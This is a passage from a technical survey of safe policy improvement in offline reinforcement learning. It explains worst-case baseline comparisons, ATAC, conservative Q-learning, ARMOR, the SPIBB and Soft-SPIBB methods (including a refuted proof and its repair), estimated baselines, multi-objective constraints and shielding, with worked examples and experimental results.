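When the environment is known, there is always an optimal deterministic policy. Petrik and colleagues prove that this does not hold when maximising the worst-case difference. In their example, the first decision is between actions A and B, and two environments are compatible with the log. The baseline chooses A and then makes a poor follow-up choice, which lowers its return by 1 in environment 1 but has no effect in environment 2.

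| Policy | Return in environment 1 | Return in environment 2 | Gain in environment 1 | Gain in environment 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| A with the better follow-up | 3 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| B | 2 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| A or B by a fair coin flip | 2.5 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Neither A nor B guarantees a gain, because each gains nothing in one of the environments. If the policy chooses A with probability p, and B otherwise, it gains p in environment 1 and 1 − p in environment 2. The smaller of these is largest at p = 1/2, so a coin flip guarantees a gain of 1/2. The best deterministic policy guarantees zero, so ruling out randomisation can reduce the guaranteed gain by more than any constant factor.

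The coin flip increases the certified gain but not necessarily the realised gain. If the two environments were equally likely, all three alternatives to the baseline would gain 0.5 on average. Randomising only spreads the gain evenly over the environments. The coin flip would fail the usual test because its worst return, 1.5, is below the baseline's best return, 2, even though the coin flip beats the baseline by 0.5 in both environments.

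### Computing the worst case

Finding the worst environment for a single policy is fairly easy. One works backwards through the states and, at each state-action pair, shifts as much probability as the set allows towards the next states with the lowest value. The choice at one pair does not restrict the choice at another. *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces* (2025) notes that the classical robust algorithms rely on this kind of factorisation.

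The difference between two policies' returns does not factorise in this way. Where both policies take the same action, a transition that lowers the new policy's return may lower the baseline's more. Whether it makes the new policy worse relative to the baseline depends on how often each policy reaches that state, which depends on the transitions chosen in other states.

Petrik and colleagues prove that the problem is NP-hard, even when the new policy is fixed and only the worst-case environment remains to be found. An efficient algorithm for it would therefore also solve many problems for which nobody knows an efficient method. Their proof uses one of these, the satisfiability problem, which is to decide whether some assignment of true and false to the variables makes a logical formula true. They turn each variable into a state with two possible transitions, one for true and one for false,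 so that choosing an environment amounts to choosing an assignment. They then set the rewards so that the difference in returns can reach −2 only if the assignment satisfies the formula. Computing the worst case would therefore determine whether the formula is satisfiable.

*Dual-Frontier* points out that a certificate can use any lower bound on the worst-case difference in place of the exact value, and it uses such bounds because exact minimisation can be too hard. The usual test is one such bound. It takes little compute and never certifies a policy worse than the baseline as long as the true environment is in the set, but it can miss large improvements.

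Petrik and colleagues propose a different shortcut, an approximate algorithm that assumes the estimated transitions are exactly right for every action the baseline takes and keeps the error e(s, a) for all other actions. The baseline's performance is then the same in every environment in the set, so the algorithm only has to find the policy with the best worst case, which is easy. They make this assumption because the baseline often produced the log, so its actions have the most entries, and because errors in its transitions often affect the baseline and the new policy similarly.

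This shortcut shrinks the set, which may then no longer contain the true environment, so the formal guarantee depends on the shortcut's assumption. The first reason also works against improvement. If a deterministic baseline produced the whole log, the log has many entries for the baseline's actions but none for the alternatives, so it gives little basis for changing anything. To support improvement, the log needs some variation in what people did.

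A simpler method, the reward-adjusted Markov decision process (RaMDP), keeps the estimated transitions and lowers the reward of poorly logged actions:

adjusted reward = r(s, a) − γR e(s, a) / (1 − γ),

where R is the largest possible reward. The penalty is the most that an error of size e(s, a) could reduce the value of what comes next. A policy's performance in the adjusted model is therefore a lower bound on its true performance. One finds the best policy in this model with ordinary methods and releases it if its adjusted performance exceeds the baseline's best case.

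The penalty is very large in long problems. At γ = 0.99 it equals 99R times the error, so an error of 0.1 lowers the reward at every step by 9.9 times the largest reward. On the 25-state grid, reducing the penalty to R would take about 490,000 entries for each state-action pair. Petrik and colleagues prove that RaMDP's lower bound is never higher than the policy's exact worst case over the set, and they found the method extremely conservative in experiments.

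They compared the methods on two simulated problems. In one, the states combined 12 stages of a customer's visit to a website with three levels of the customer's condition, such as satisfaction, and the baseline ignored the customer's condition. With few samples, the approximate algorithm did much better than the other methods, while plain optimisation could do much worse than the baseline. The other problem was trading energy with a battery. The physics of the battery was known and only the price movements were uncertain, which greatly reduced the data needed. The approximate algorithm did best in most cases there too.

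These results support the claim that the method gains more than the cautious alternatives. They are weaker evidence of safety, because averages over 40 runs for the website and five for the battery are a poor measure of how often a method returns a bad policy.

### Large state spaces

A robot's joint angles and speeds can take infinitely many combinations of values, so one cannot count log entries for each state. Cheng, Xie and colleagues (2022) adapted the worst-case difference to such problems in *Adversarially Trained Actor Critic for Offline Reinforcement Learning*. They call the principle relative pessimism, which means using a pessimistic estimate of the policy's advantage over the baseline, whereas absolute pessimism uses a pessimistic estimate of the policy's return. The baseline here is the policy that collected the log.

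Their method, ATAC, trains two neural networks against each other. The actor is the new policy π. The critic f(s, a) predicts the return from taking action a in state s and following π afterwards. Two quantities connect them:

- L(π, f), the average over the log of f(s, π) − f(s, a), where f(s, π) is the average prediction over the new policy's actions and a is the logged action.
- E(π, f), the average squared gap between f(s, a) and the value it should have, which is the reward plus γ times the expected prediction for the next state.

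Training adjusts the critic to minimise L + βE, which makes the new policy look as bad as possible relative to the baseline while limiting the critic's error on the log. Training also adjusts the actor to maximise L. A small β allows critics that fit the log poorly, which makes the method more pessimistic.

The guarantee comes from an argument much like the one for the set of environments. Let Q be the true value function of π. A standard identity gives L(π, Q) = (1 − γ)[J(π) − J(baseline)]. Since Q fits perfectly, E(π, Q) = 0. The trained critic f minimises L + βE, and E is never negative, so

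L(π, f) ≤ L(π, f) + βE(π, f) ≤ L(π, Q) = (1 − γ)[J(π) − J(baseline)].

The actor therefore maximises a lower bound on the true advantage. L is zero for the baseline itself, whichever critic is used, so the best attainable bound is at least zero. This holds for every β ≥ 0. When β = 0, the method does not use the rewards, and the safe choice is to imitate the baseline.

Cheng and colleagues prove a weaker result for a log of N entries. The policy may fall short of the baseline by order √(d/N) + βd/N, plus an error from imperfect optimisation, where d measures the size of the policy and critic families. The shortfall vanishes as the log grows if β grows more slowly than N. But the result doesn't specify its constants, so a hospital could not use it to calculate ζ for its own log.

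ATAC can also provably compete with any policy the log covers well. If β grows like N^(2/3), the shortfall relative to such a policy is of order √C (d/N)^(1/3), where C measures how poorly the log covers that policy. Halving this shortfall takes eight times as much data. In theory, the same choice of β also keeps the learned policy from falling far below the baseline.

Both results assume that the family of critics can represent the true value function of every policy considered, and that the optimiser's average error shrinks over time. The comparison with the baseline also requires the family of policies to include the baseline. Cheng and colleagues used Adam, a standard neural-network optimiser that doesn't guarantee shrinking average error.

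They tested ATAC on D4RL, a benchmark of logs from simulated robots. A score of 0 matches a random policy, and a score of 100 matches an expert. The table compares the policy that collected the data with ATAC and with an otherwise similar method that uses absolute pessimism.

| Log | Data-collecting policy | ATAC | Absolute pessimism |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-legged walker, earlier training data | 14.8 | 92.5 | 89.8 |
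| Half-cheetah, medium and expert data | 64.3 | 94.8 | 39.7 |
| One-legged hopper, medium and expert data | 64.7 | 111.9 | 46.5 |
| Robotic hand with a pen, human demonstrations | 207.8 | 53.1 | 61.7 |
| Robotic hand relocating an object, human demonstrations | 86.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

ATAC's median score over ten training runs beat the baseline on all 12 logs from walking and running robots, while the absolute version's did so on nine. On one hopper log, ATAC beat the baseline for values of β from 0.01 to 10, while the absolute version did so only in a narrow range. A wide range matters because β can't be chosen reliably from a log alone. Cheng and colleagues chose β for the scores in the table by trying policies in the simulator, which a hospital could not do.

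ATAC fell below the baseline, usually by a lot, on all eight logs that contained human demonstrations or imitations of them. No other offline method in the comparison improved on the baseline either. Cheng and colleagues suspect that people's actions depended on more than the recorded state, so that no policy in the family could reproduce the baseline. The same problem could arise in a hospital, where the baseline is what doctors do, whereas the robots' baselines were computer policies. The training procedure gives no sign when the policy family cannot reproduce the baseline.

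### Guarantees for conservative value learning

Other offline methods lower the predicted value of unfamiliar actions and also come with theorems about "ζ-safe" improvement. The best known is conservative Q-learning. Kumar, Zhou and colleagues (2020), in *Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, add a penalty during training that pushes down the predicted values of actions the new policy favours and pushes up those of logged actions. They prove that J(new) ≥ J(baseline) − ζ with probability 1 − δ, where

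ζ = K · average of √( |A| (1 + D(s)) / N(s) ) − [ Ĵ(new) − Ĵ(baseline) ].

N(s) is the number of entries for state s, Ĵ is performance in the estimated model, and the average is over the states the new policy would visit in that model. The multiplier K is 2[C₁/(1 − γ) + γRC₂/(1 − γ)²], where the constants C₁ and C₂ depend on δ.

D(s) is the chi-square divergence between the two policies in state s, the same quantity that makes importance weights grow exponentially with the number of steps. The bound includes D(s) only as an average over states, so it avoids this exponential growth, and K grows with the square of the effective length of the problem, 1/(1 − γ).

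In the theorem, ζ is calculated from the log and the trained policy, so the user cannot choose it, and it can be too large to be useful. Suppose γ = 0.99, R = C₁ = C₂ = 1, there are four actions, and the log has 10,000 entries for every state. If the new policy is identical to the baseline, ζ is 400, although the true shortfall is zero and no two policies can differ by more than 200. The formula bounds the error for each policy separately, so uncertainty that affects both equally does not cancel out.

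The theorem also describes an exact solution in a model estimated by counting, whereas Kumar and colleagues used neural networks in their experiments. In the comparison by Cheng and colleagues, conservative Q-learning scored 37.5 on the pen demonstrations and 0.2 on the relocation ones, while the baselines scored 207.8 and 86.1. These results do not contradict the theorem, but they show that a "ζ-safe" label means little without a value for ζ.

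Later methods have similar theorems with different assumptions. In *Conservative State Value Estimation for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Chen, Yan and colleagues (2023) penalise unfamiliar states instead of unfamiliar actions. Their ζ has the same structure, an error term minus the estimated gain. They assume that the penalised states all appear in the log. Their lower bound on values also requires a penalty large enough to outweigh the sampling error.

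Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *DOMAIN*, use ζ with the opposite sign. In their theorem, the new policy beats the baseline by at least ζ, so a large ζ is good. ζ equals a term that grows with the penalty weight, minus the sampling error and the error of a learned environment model. They argue that a large enough weight makes ζ positive, but this relies on the new policy staying close to the baseline. The model error also can't be calculated exactly from the log, because it is the learned model's distance from the true environment.

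In *Offline Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Policy Improvement Operators*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2023) calculate a small shift to the baseline's action in the direction that raises the action's predicted value. The shift requires continuous actions, such as motor forces, but their safe improvement theorem assumes discrete states and actions.

### Baselines that did not produce the log

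Sometimes the baseline is not the policy that collected the data. A robot's log may come from a different task, for example, while an engineer has already written a controller for the new task. *Adversarial Model for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Bhardwaj, Xie and colleagues, 2023) handles this case with a method called ARMOR. ARMOR returns to the original objective, maximising the smallest J_M(new) − J_M(baseline) over compatible environments, but M is now a neural network that predicts rewards and next states. A model is compatible if it fits the log almost as well as the best-fitting model does.

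A row of five cells illustrates the guarantee. The agent starts in the middle and receives a reward of 0.1 at the left end or 1 at the right end. The log comes from a policy that always goes left, and the baseline always goes right. Typical offline methods learn to go left, since they have no data about the right. ARMOR copies the baseline and goes right, even without evidence that right is better, because some models compatible with the data have a large reward on the right, and in those models a policy that went left would do worse than the baseline.

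ARMOR was tested on 14 logs, against a near-expert baseline policy that often took actions missing from the log. It was no worse than the baseline on all 14 and strictly better on five. "No worse" meant that the confidence intervals overlapped, which is a lenient standard.

Bhardwaj and colleagues warn that the guarantee fails if training does not find a model close to the worst one. An incomplete search overestimates the worst-case difference, so a policy that is worse than the baseline can pass. The conservative bounds in *Dual-Frontier* err safely, by underestimating the difference, but an adversarially trained network may not.

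Bhardwaj and colleagues also identify a limit on every version of this objective. No policy can beat the baseline in an environment where the baseline is already optimal. If even one such environment is compatible with the data, no policy has a positive worst-case difference and no improvement can be certified. Running ARMOR again on the same log with its own output as the baseline achieves nothing. A policy that beat this output in every compatible environment would also have had a larger worst-case advantage over the original baseline, so the first run would have returned it instead.

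The choice of baseline therefore determines what the method aims for. This objective cannot improve on some baselines that look unreasonable, such as a policy that is optimal only in the most optimistic compatible environment. *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces* also observes that different reference policies lead to different behaviour.

One can avoid choosing a baseline by comparing the new policy with the best policy for each environment. *Flexible Near Optimal Policies under Model Uncertainty* (2026) does this and recommends a set of acceptable actions in each situation, from which the user chooses. Its guarantee limits the loss relative to the best policy, however the user combines those actions over time, but the new policy could still be worse than the current one. Minimising this kind of worst-case loss is also NP-hard.

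### Hidden influences on the log

The set of compatible environments can also allow for factors that the log omits. Suppose doctors gave a drug mainly to patients who looked stronger, and nobody recorded how they looked. The drug would appear more effective than it is. One can account for this by assuming a limit on the hidden factor's influence and including every environment within that limit.

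*Efficient and Sharp Off-Policy Learning under Unobserved Confounding* (2025) chooses the policy with the largest worst-case improvement over a baseline in a set of this kind. In its experiments, only its estimator remained robust as the hidden influence grew stronger.

*Policy Learning under Unobserved Confounding* (2025) derives an explicit formula for the best rule when the only decision is whether to treat. The rule uses the range of treatment effects compatible with the data and the assumed limit for each type of patient. It treats if the whole range is above zero, does not treat if the whole range is below zero, and keeps the baseline's decision if the range includes zero. For example, if a drug's effect on survival could be anywhere from a loss of two months to a gain of five, the rule gives it only to patients who already receive it. More records reduce sampling error but not the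 part of the range due to the hidden factor, so for some patients the rule keeps the baseline's decision however much data the hospital collects.

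## Copying the baseline where the data are thin

Keeping the current decision wherever the data cannot show whether another would be better is cautious and easy to compute. Laroche and colleagues showed this for problems with many successive decisions. Their method, SPIBB, does not require a search for the worst environment compatible with the data, which Petrik and colleagues proved NP-hard, so it takes about as long as plain optimisation.

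### One state, step by step

SPIBB needs the log, the baseline's action probabilities and a count threshold N∧. It works as follows.

1. Count how often the log contains each state-action pair.
2. Put every pair with fewer than N∧ entries in the "bootstrapped" set. (The name has nothing to do with the statistical bootstrap.)
3. Starting from the baseline, compute the value of each action under the current policy in the estimated model.
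4. In each state, give the bootstrapped actions exactly the baseline's probabilities. Give all the remaining probability to the well-tested action with the highest value.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 until the policy stops changing.

Laroche and colleagues prove that, among policies that copy the baseline on the bootstrapped pairs, this ends at the best one in the estimated model. Here is the update for one state with four actions and N∧ = 10.

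| Action | Log entries | Estimated value | Baseline | SPIBB | Relaxed variant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 1 | 0.4 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 30 | 2 | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.8 |
| 3 | 8 | 3 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| 4 | 3 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0 |
| Estimated value of the state | | | 1.6 | 2.0 | 2.2 |

Actions 3 and 4 have fewer than ten entries, so SPIBB leaves their probabilities at 0.2 and 0.1. It gives the remaining 0.7 to action 2, the better of the two well-tested actions, which raises the estimated value of the state from 1.6 to 2.0. Plain optimisation would always take action 3, whose estimated value of 3.0 is based on eight trials.

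The estimates for actions 3 and 4 could be badly wrong without affecting SPIBB's advantage over the baseline. If action 4 is really worth 10, the baseline earns 2.6 in this state and SPIBB earns 3.0. The difference is still 0.4 because both policies take action 4 equally often. SPIBB gets this kind of cancellation by restricting the policies it can choose from, whereas Petrik and colleagues got it by comparing two policies within each environment.

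The last column of the table shows a relaxed variant, Π≤b, which may lower the probability of a rarely logged action but never raise it. It goes through the actions from highest estimated value to lowest, giving each rarely logged action its baseline probability, until it reaches a well-tested action, which gets all the remaining probability. Action 3 therefore keeps 0.2, action 2 receives 0.8 and action 4 receives nothing. The estimated value is higher than SPIBB's, but the variant has dropped action 4 based on three trials. If action 4's true value is 10, the variant still earns 2.2, which is less than the baseline's 2.6.

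### The safety theorem

Laroche and colleagues prove that SPIBB's policy satisfies J(new) ≥ J(baseline) − ζ with probability at least 1 − δ, where

ζ = (4V / (1 − γ)) · √( (2 / N∧) ln(2 |S| |A| 2^|S| / δ) ) − [ Ĵ(new) − Ĵ(baseline) ].

V is the largest possible size of a return, and Ĵ is performance in the estimated model. So the slack is an error term minus the estimated gain.

This is hard to prove because the new policy still takes rarely logged actions, whose outcomes the estimated model may get completely wrong. Laroche and colleagues get around this by grouping decisions. Suppose a policy takes a well-tested action and then takes rarely logged ones in the next few states. Every policy that SPIBB may return gives those rarely logged actions the baseline's probabilities. The stretch from one well-tested action up to the next therefore unfolds in the same way under all of these policies,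 and one can treat it as a single long action.

Each long action starts with a well-tested action, so the log contains at least N∧ examples of it. Because the baseline produced the log, these examples also follow the right distribution. With probability 1 − δ, the estimated outcomes of all long actions are then within

ε = √( (2 / N∧) ln(2 |S| |A| 2^|S| / δ) )

of the true ones, and the performance of any allowed policy in the estimated model is within 2Vε/(1 − γ) of its true performance. The baseline is itself an allowed policy. Applying the bound once to the new policy and once to the baseline gives

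J(new) − J(baseline) ≥ Ĵ(new) − Ĵ(baseline) − 4Vε / (1 − γ),

which is the theorem. The bound holds for all allowed policies at once, so the search needs no correction here either.

The estimated gain is never negative, since SPIBB can always return the baseline. If the gain exceeds the error term, ζ is negative and the theorem certifies a real improvement. The user sets N∧ rather than ζ, and learns the exact ζ only after training. Scholl and colleagues use a simpler version that drops the estimated gain, so the slack is larger but can be computed before training.

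Petrik and colleagues' bound for plain optimisation depends on the smallest count among state-action pairs, so one rarely logged pair can determine the error term. This made the bound trivial in all of Laroche and colleagues' experiments. SPIBB's theorem replaces the smallest count with a threshold, N∧, that the user chooses. A higher threshold shrinks the error term but leaves fewer actions whose probabilities the new policy may change. The thresholds that work in practice are much lower than the theorem requires. On the five-by-five grid with N∧ = 20 and δ = 0.05, for example, the error term is about 128, although no two policies there can differ in value by more than 1.

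The theorem does not cover the relaxed variant. Its proof relies on the long actions being the same for every policy, which is no longer true once a policy may drop rarely logged actions.

### Results on the grid

On the five-by-five grid, the agent moves in the chosen direction 75% of the time, to one side or the other 20% of the time, and backwards 5%. It receives a reward of 1 for reaching the far corner, discounted at γ = 0.95. Laroche and colleagues used logs of 10 to 10,000 runs.

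In the worst 1% of repetitions, the relaxed variant's average performance stayed above the baseline. SPIBB did slightly worse and fell below the baseline only when the threshold was low and the logs contained ten runs. With N∧ = 20, both were more cautious but still came close to the optimum of 0.6 on large logs. These results are good evidence that copying the baseline prevents the catastrophic policies that plain optimisation produced. They do not test the theorem, which gives no useful guarantee at these thresholds.

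The other methods in the comparison had also lost most of their formal protection. Laroche and colleagues ran the t-test version of Thomas and colleagues' held-out test. They set δ to 0.9 because it gave the best compromise between average and worst-case performance, but this value allows a certificate to be wrong nine times out of ten. They also scored eleven mixtures of the baseline and a new policy on the held-out runs and kept the one with the highest bound, which breaks the rule of testing a single candidate. At this setting the test was nearly safe on the grid, though less effective than SPIBB. The experiment therefore compares tuned algorithms and does not show how a held-out test at δ = 0.05 would have performed.

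The penalty in the reward-adjusted method of Petrik and colleagues is a constant divided by √N(s, a). In theory, the constant should be about 100 for this kind of problem, but Laroche and colleagues found that the method worked well only at 0.003. At 0.004 or more, the agent avoided the goal because the log contained too little data near it, and at 0.002 or less, the penalty had almost no effect. The classical robust method, which maximises a policy's worst-case return, was also too cautious, and its policies stayed in the middle of the grid, where the log had the most entries. Both methods include a safety test, but it failed every time, so Laroche and colleagues reported the methods' performance without it.

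SPIBB's theorem assumes that the baseline collected the log. Laroche and colleagues tested how much this matters by using their randomly collected logs while still copying the original baseline. Both versions of SPIBB still clearly outperformed the other methods, and were unsafe only with N∧ of 10 or less on logs of at most 20 runs. The relaxed variant now did slightly worse than SPIBB. A sensible baseline tends to avoid bad actions, so an action that is rare in its log is probably a poor one and dropping it usually helps, but an action's rarity in a random log doesn't indicate that it is poor.

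### Neural networks and pseudo-counts

SPIBB also works without an explicit model of the environment. Deep Q-networks (DQN) are neural networks that predict the value of each action. Training moves each prediction towards a target, which is the logged reward plus γ times the value of the best action in the next state. SPIBB-DQN changes only the last part of the target. If the next state is the one in the table above, the ordinary target uses the highest value, 3. SPIBB-DQN uses

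0.2 × 3 + 0.1 × 0 + 0.7 × 2 = 2.0,

so an overestimate for a rarely logged action enters the target only with the baseline's probability. Laroche and colleagues prove that with finitely many states and actions, and exact learning, this leads to the same policy as the version with a model.

In a continuous problem, no state occurs twice, so every exact count is zero or one. Laroche and colleagues replace the counts with pseudo-counts, which sum the similarity of each logged entry to the state-action pair being evaluated. An entry with the same action contributes 1 minus its distance from the state, or nothing if the distance is more than 1. Entries at distances 0.25, 0.5 and 2 give a pseudo-count of 0.75 + 0.5 + 0 = 1.25. This heuristic suits problems in which nearby states behave alike. Plain distance would be a poor guide for images, because two images that differ in a few pixels can require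 opposite decisions. The safety theorem does not cover pseudo-counts or neural networks.

Laroche and colleagues tested SPIBB-DQN on a simulated helicopter. Its state is its position and velocity in two dimensions, and each of its nine actions combines thrusts. The helicopter earns a reward of up to 10 if it is near a target corner when it leaves the area, and −1 if it goes too fast. The baseline was a partly trained network with some randomness added. For each log size, they generated 20 logs and trained 15 times on each log.

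With N∧ = 0, SPIBB-DQN is ordinary DQN, which got the lowest possible score in the worst 10% of its training runs. With N∧ of 1 or more, SPIBB-DQN beat the baseline on average, and with 8 or more it also beat it in the worst 10% of runs. Three hundred runs are too few to estimate the worst 1% reliably. In a preliminary test on a single log, ordinary DQN learned very different policies depending only on the random numbers used in training, while SPIBB-DQN was stable with N∧ of 4 or more. Some of the danger in offline learning with neural networks therefore comes from the training process, even when the log stays the same.

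### Soft-SPIBB and its flawed proof

A fixed threshold treats similar cases very differently. With N∧ = 10, an action with nine entries cannot change at all, while an action with ten can take over the whole state. Nadjahi, Laroche and Tachet des Combes (2019), in *Safe Policy Improvement with Soft Baseline Bootstrapping*, replaced the threshold with an error budget. Their method, Soft-SPIBB, allows any policy that satisfies

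Σ e(s, a) · |π(a | s) − π_baseline(a | s)| ≤ b

in every state s. The sum runs over the actions, b is the budget, and e(s, a) is an error bound proportional to 1/√N(s, a). Changing the probability of a rarely logged action is possible but expensive.

In the four-action state above, with e = 1/√N and a budget of 0.1, moving probability from action 1 to action 3 gives the largest gain per unit of budget. Each unit moved uses 0.158 + 0.354 = 0.512 of the budget and raises the value by 2, so the budget allows a move of about 0.195. SPIBB would never raise the probability of action 3, which has eight entries, but here it rises from 0.2 to about 0.4, and the estimated value of the state rises from 1.6 to 1.99.

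Nadjahi and colleagues can solve this problem exactly in each state by linear programming. They also give an approximate algorithm, which moves probability from the worst action to the one with the largest gain per unit of error until the error budget runs out. The approximate algorithm took only about twice as long as plain optimisation. On randomly generated problems with a strong baseline, it beat SPIBB both on average and in the worst 1% of repetitions. It also did better than SPIBB on the helicopter task and was less sensitive to its setting.

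Nadjahi and colleagues described Soft-SPIBB as provably safe, and offered two theorems. One concerns policies that stay within the budget and are also "advantageous", which means that in every state their choice of action looks at least as good as the baseline's, assuming the baseline makes all later decisions. Such a policy can fall short of the baseline by at most bV/(1 − γ). But Soft-SPIBB updates its policy repeatedly, and after more than one update the result need not be advantageous. For the repeated version, Nadjahi and colleagues relied on a different theorem, with the assumption that uncertainty does not grow too fast along a run:

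average of e(s′, a′) over the baseline's next step ≤ κ e(s, a), for some κ < 1/γ.

Scholl and colleagues showed that this assumption fails in very simple problems. In their counterexample, the only action in the starting state leads to one of n final states with equal probability. If n = 2 and the log has 100 runs that split evenly, the starting state has 100 entries and each final state has 50. Since e is proportional to 1/√N, the error is √2 ≈ 1.41 times as large in the final states as at the start. At γ = 0.95, the assumption allows a factor of at most 1.05.

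An uneven split makes the ratio even larger, and with n final states it is always at least √n. Two final states are therefore enough to violate the assumption when γ exceeds about 0.71. A larger log does not help, because it reduces both errors in the same proportion. Any decision that can lead to many different situations has a similar effect. Scholl and colleagues also checked the randomly generated problems that Nadjahi and colleagues had used. For discount factors above 0.6, they found no combination of baseline and log for which the assumption held throughout.

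The counterexample invalidates the proof that Soft-SPIBB is safe, but it doesn't show that Soft-SPIBB is unsafe, and the experimental results still stand. However, papers published between the original proof and the counterexample had repeated the safety claim, and a hospital that chose Soft-SPIBB for its guarantee would not have had one.

Scholl and colleagues repair the method using the theorem on advantageous policies. They add the advantage condition as a constraint on every update, so that repeated updates cannot break it. They also fix a gap in the theorem's proof, which applied Hoeffding's inequality to action values computed from the estimated model. The inequality concerns averages of independent quantities, and these values are not such averages. The repaired version estimates an action's value as the average return that follows it in the log.

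The new proof is short. The difference in performance between two policies is a discounted sum, over the states that the new policy visits, of

Σ [π(a | s) − π_baseline(a | s)] · Q(s, a),

where Q(s, a) is the true value of taking action a and then following the baseline. Replacing Q with its estimate changes each of these terms by at most bG, because of the budget, where G is the largest possible size of a return. What remains is at least zero, because of the advantage condition. Adding up over time gives a shortfall of at most bG/(1 − γ), with probability 1 − δ. The proof requires the returns that go into each average to be independent. Returns from two visits to the same state in one run overlap, so they do not qualify.

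Scholl and colleagues compared the algorithms over 10,000 repetitions on randomly generated problems and on Wet Chicken, in which a boat earns more reward the closer it stays to a waterfall but starts again if it goes over. The repaired algorithm did almost as well as the original. The best member of the SPIBB family on both problems was another new variant, which counts only increases in an action's probability against the budget and, like Π≤b, has no proof of safety. The comparison used the settings that maximised performance, which meant δ = 1 for all the Soft-SPIBB algorithms. At δ = 1 the safety bound is only guaranteed to hold with probability at least zero, so even the provably safe version had no effective guarantee in these experiments.

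### Estimating an unknown baseline

SPIBB can copy the baseline's action probabilities only if they are known, and hospitals usually don't know them. *Safe Policy Improvement with an Estimated Baseline Policy* (Simão, Laroche and Tachet des Combes, 2020) estimates them from the log as N(s, a)/N(s), the share of visits to state s in which action a was taken. For a state that never appears in the log, it assumes that all actions are equally likely.

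They argue that any method with slack ζ and failure probability δ keeps a guarantee relative to the true baseline, with failure probability δ + 2δ′ and slack

ζ + (2R / (1 − γ)) · √( (3 |S| |A| + 4 ln(1/δ′)) / (2n) ),

where R is the largest possible reward, n is the number of logged runs and the user chooses δ′. The added term covers the difference in performance between the estimated baseline and the true one. It depends on the number of runs rather than the number of entries, because the entries within one run depend on each other. For the five-by-five grid with 10,000 runs and δ′ = 0.025, it is about 5, five times the largest possible return.

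No choice of N∧ can reduce this term. Simão and colleagues explain that if one could, it would be possible to take an empty log, pretend that an optimal policy had produced it, and obtain a guaranteed improvement on that policy. One step of their argument is informal. The original guarantee is for a baseline that existed before the log, but they estimate the baseline from the log itself. They reason that the estimated baseline could have produced the log, and was even more likely to do so than the true baseline. Their result for Soft-SPIBB also inherits the flaw that Scholl and colleagues found later.

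In the helicopter experiment, Simão and colleagues trained a neural network to imitate the baseline and gave SPIBB the imitation. They repeated this on 1,000 logs of each size. The table shows the policies' mean return and how often a policy scored above the true baseline's average.

| Policy | Above baseline, 3,000 entries | Mean return, 3,000 entries | Above baseline, 10,000 entries | Mean return, 10,000 entries |
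|---|---|---|---|---|
| True baseline | 50% | 2.27 | 50% | 2.27 |
| Imitation of the baseline | 0.2% | 1.47 | 3% | 1.88 |
| SPIBB with true baseline | 93% | 2.85 | 99% | 3.34 |
| SPIBB with imitation | 58% | 2.29 | 97% | 2.97 |
| Soft-SPIBB with true baseline | 99% | 2.99 | 100% | 3.54 |
| Soft-SPIBB with imitation | 76% | 2.48 | 99.6% | 3.30 |
| Plain optimisation | 0.1% | −0.77 | 8% | 0.25 |

With 10,000 entries, not knowing the baseline did little harm. With 3,000 entries, it removed most of the reliability, and a tenth of the policies that SPIBB learned from the imitation scored 1.86 or less. Even so, these policies did much better on average than the imitation itself. Here too, a method with a higher average can be less safe. With 10,000 entries, the reward-adjusted method had a mean of 3.16, higher than SPIBB with the imitation, but its worst 1% of policies scored 0.23 or less, compared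 with 2.15 or less for SPIBB.

The estimate also misses any unrecorded information that doctors reacted to, the problem Cheng and colleagues suspected in the human demonstrations. The shares in the log then describe an average doctor who ignores that information and may do worse than the real doctors.

### Several objectives at once

A single reward often combines several goals, and a policy can raise the total while making one of them worse. Suppose doctors score 10 for survival and 5 for freedom from side effects, and a new policy scores 14 and 2. The total rises from 15 to 16, so the new policy would pass a safety test based only on the total. *Multi-Objective SPIBB* (Satija, Pineau and colleagues, 2021) requires the new policy to be at most ζ worse than the baseline on each objective, with probability at least 1 − δ that this holds for all objectives at once. Among the policies that pass,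 the method picks the one that maximises a weighted sum of the objectives. The user chooses the weights, and the guarantee for each objective holds even if they are chosen badly.

Satija and colleagues use Soft-SPIBB's error budget and impose the advantage condition on each objective separately, so they do not need the assumption that Scholl and colleagues refuted. But Satija and colleagues check the condition with values from the estimated model, so the gap concerning Hoeffding's inequality may also affect their proof.

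Adding objectives widens the error bound only slightly, because their number enters it through the square root of a logarithm. On a grid with 25 states and four actions, going from one objective to ten would widen the bound by about 4%. The larger drawback is that the method misses some improvements. It applies the constraints in each state separately, so it cannot accept slightly more side effects in one situation in return for far fewer in another, even if the policy as a whole would be better on both counts.

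Satija and colleagues tested the method on a gridworld with a safety objective, where it needed less data than existing approaches. They also applied it to choosing intravenous fluids and blood-pressure drugs for patients with sepsis. The method extends to fixed limits, such as a maximum rate of some complication. If the algorithm cannot confirm from the data that a policy meets the limit, it returns "no solution found".

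### Adding a shield

SPIBB also copies the baseline's mistakes. If the baseline sometimes takes a dangerous action that the log seldom shows, SPIBB's new policy must take it just as often. Galesloot and colleagues add a shield to SPIBB to filter out such actions. Engineers usually compute a shield from a known model of the environment, but Galesloot and colleagues compute theirs from the log. The user has to specify which states are unsafe, which are targets, and which transitions are possible.

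Each possible transition gets an interval that should contain its true probability. If the state-action pair has N entries in the data, the interval extends √(ln(2/δ′)/(2N)) to either side of the estimate, where δ′ is the total permitted failure probability divided by the number of transitions. With 800 transitions and a total permitted failure probability of 0.1, a pair with 50 entries gets a margin of 0.31, so a transition with an estimated probability of 0.5 could have a true probability anywhere from 0.19 to 0.81.

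For each action, they then find the lowest probability within these intervals of reaching a target before any unsafe state, assuming that all later actions are as safe as possible. The shield blocks the action if the corresponding risk of failure is above a limit θ. They divide the probability that the baseline gave to blocked actions equally among the remaining actions. SPIBB then runs with this shielded baseline and treats blocked actions as if they were rarely logged, so their probability stays at zero.

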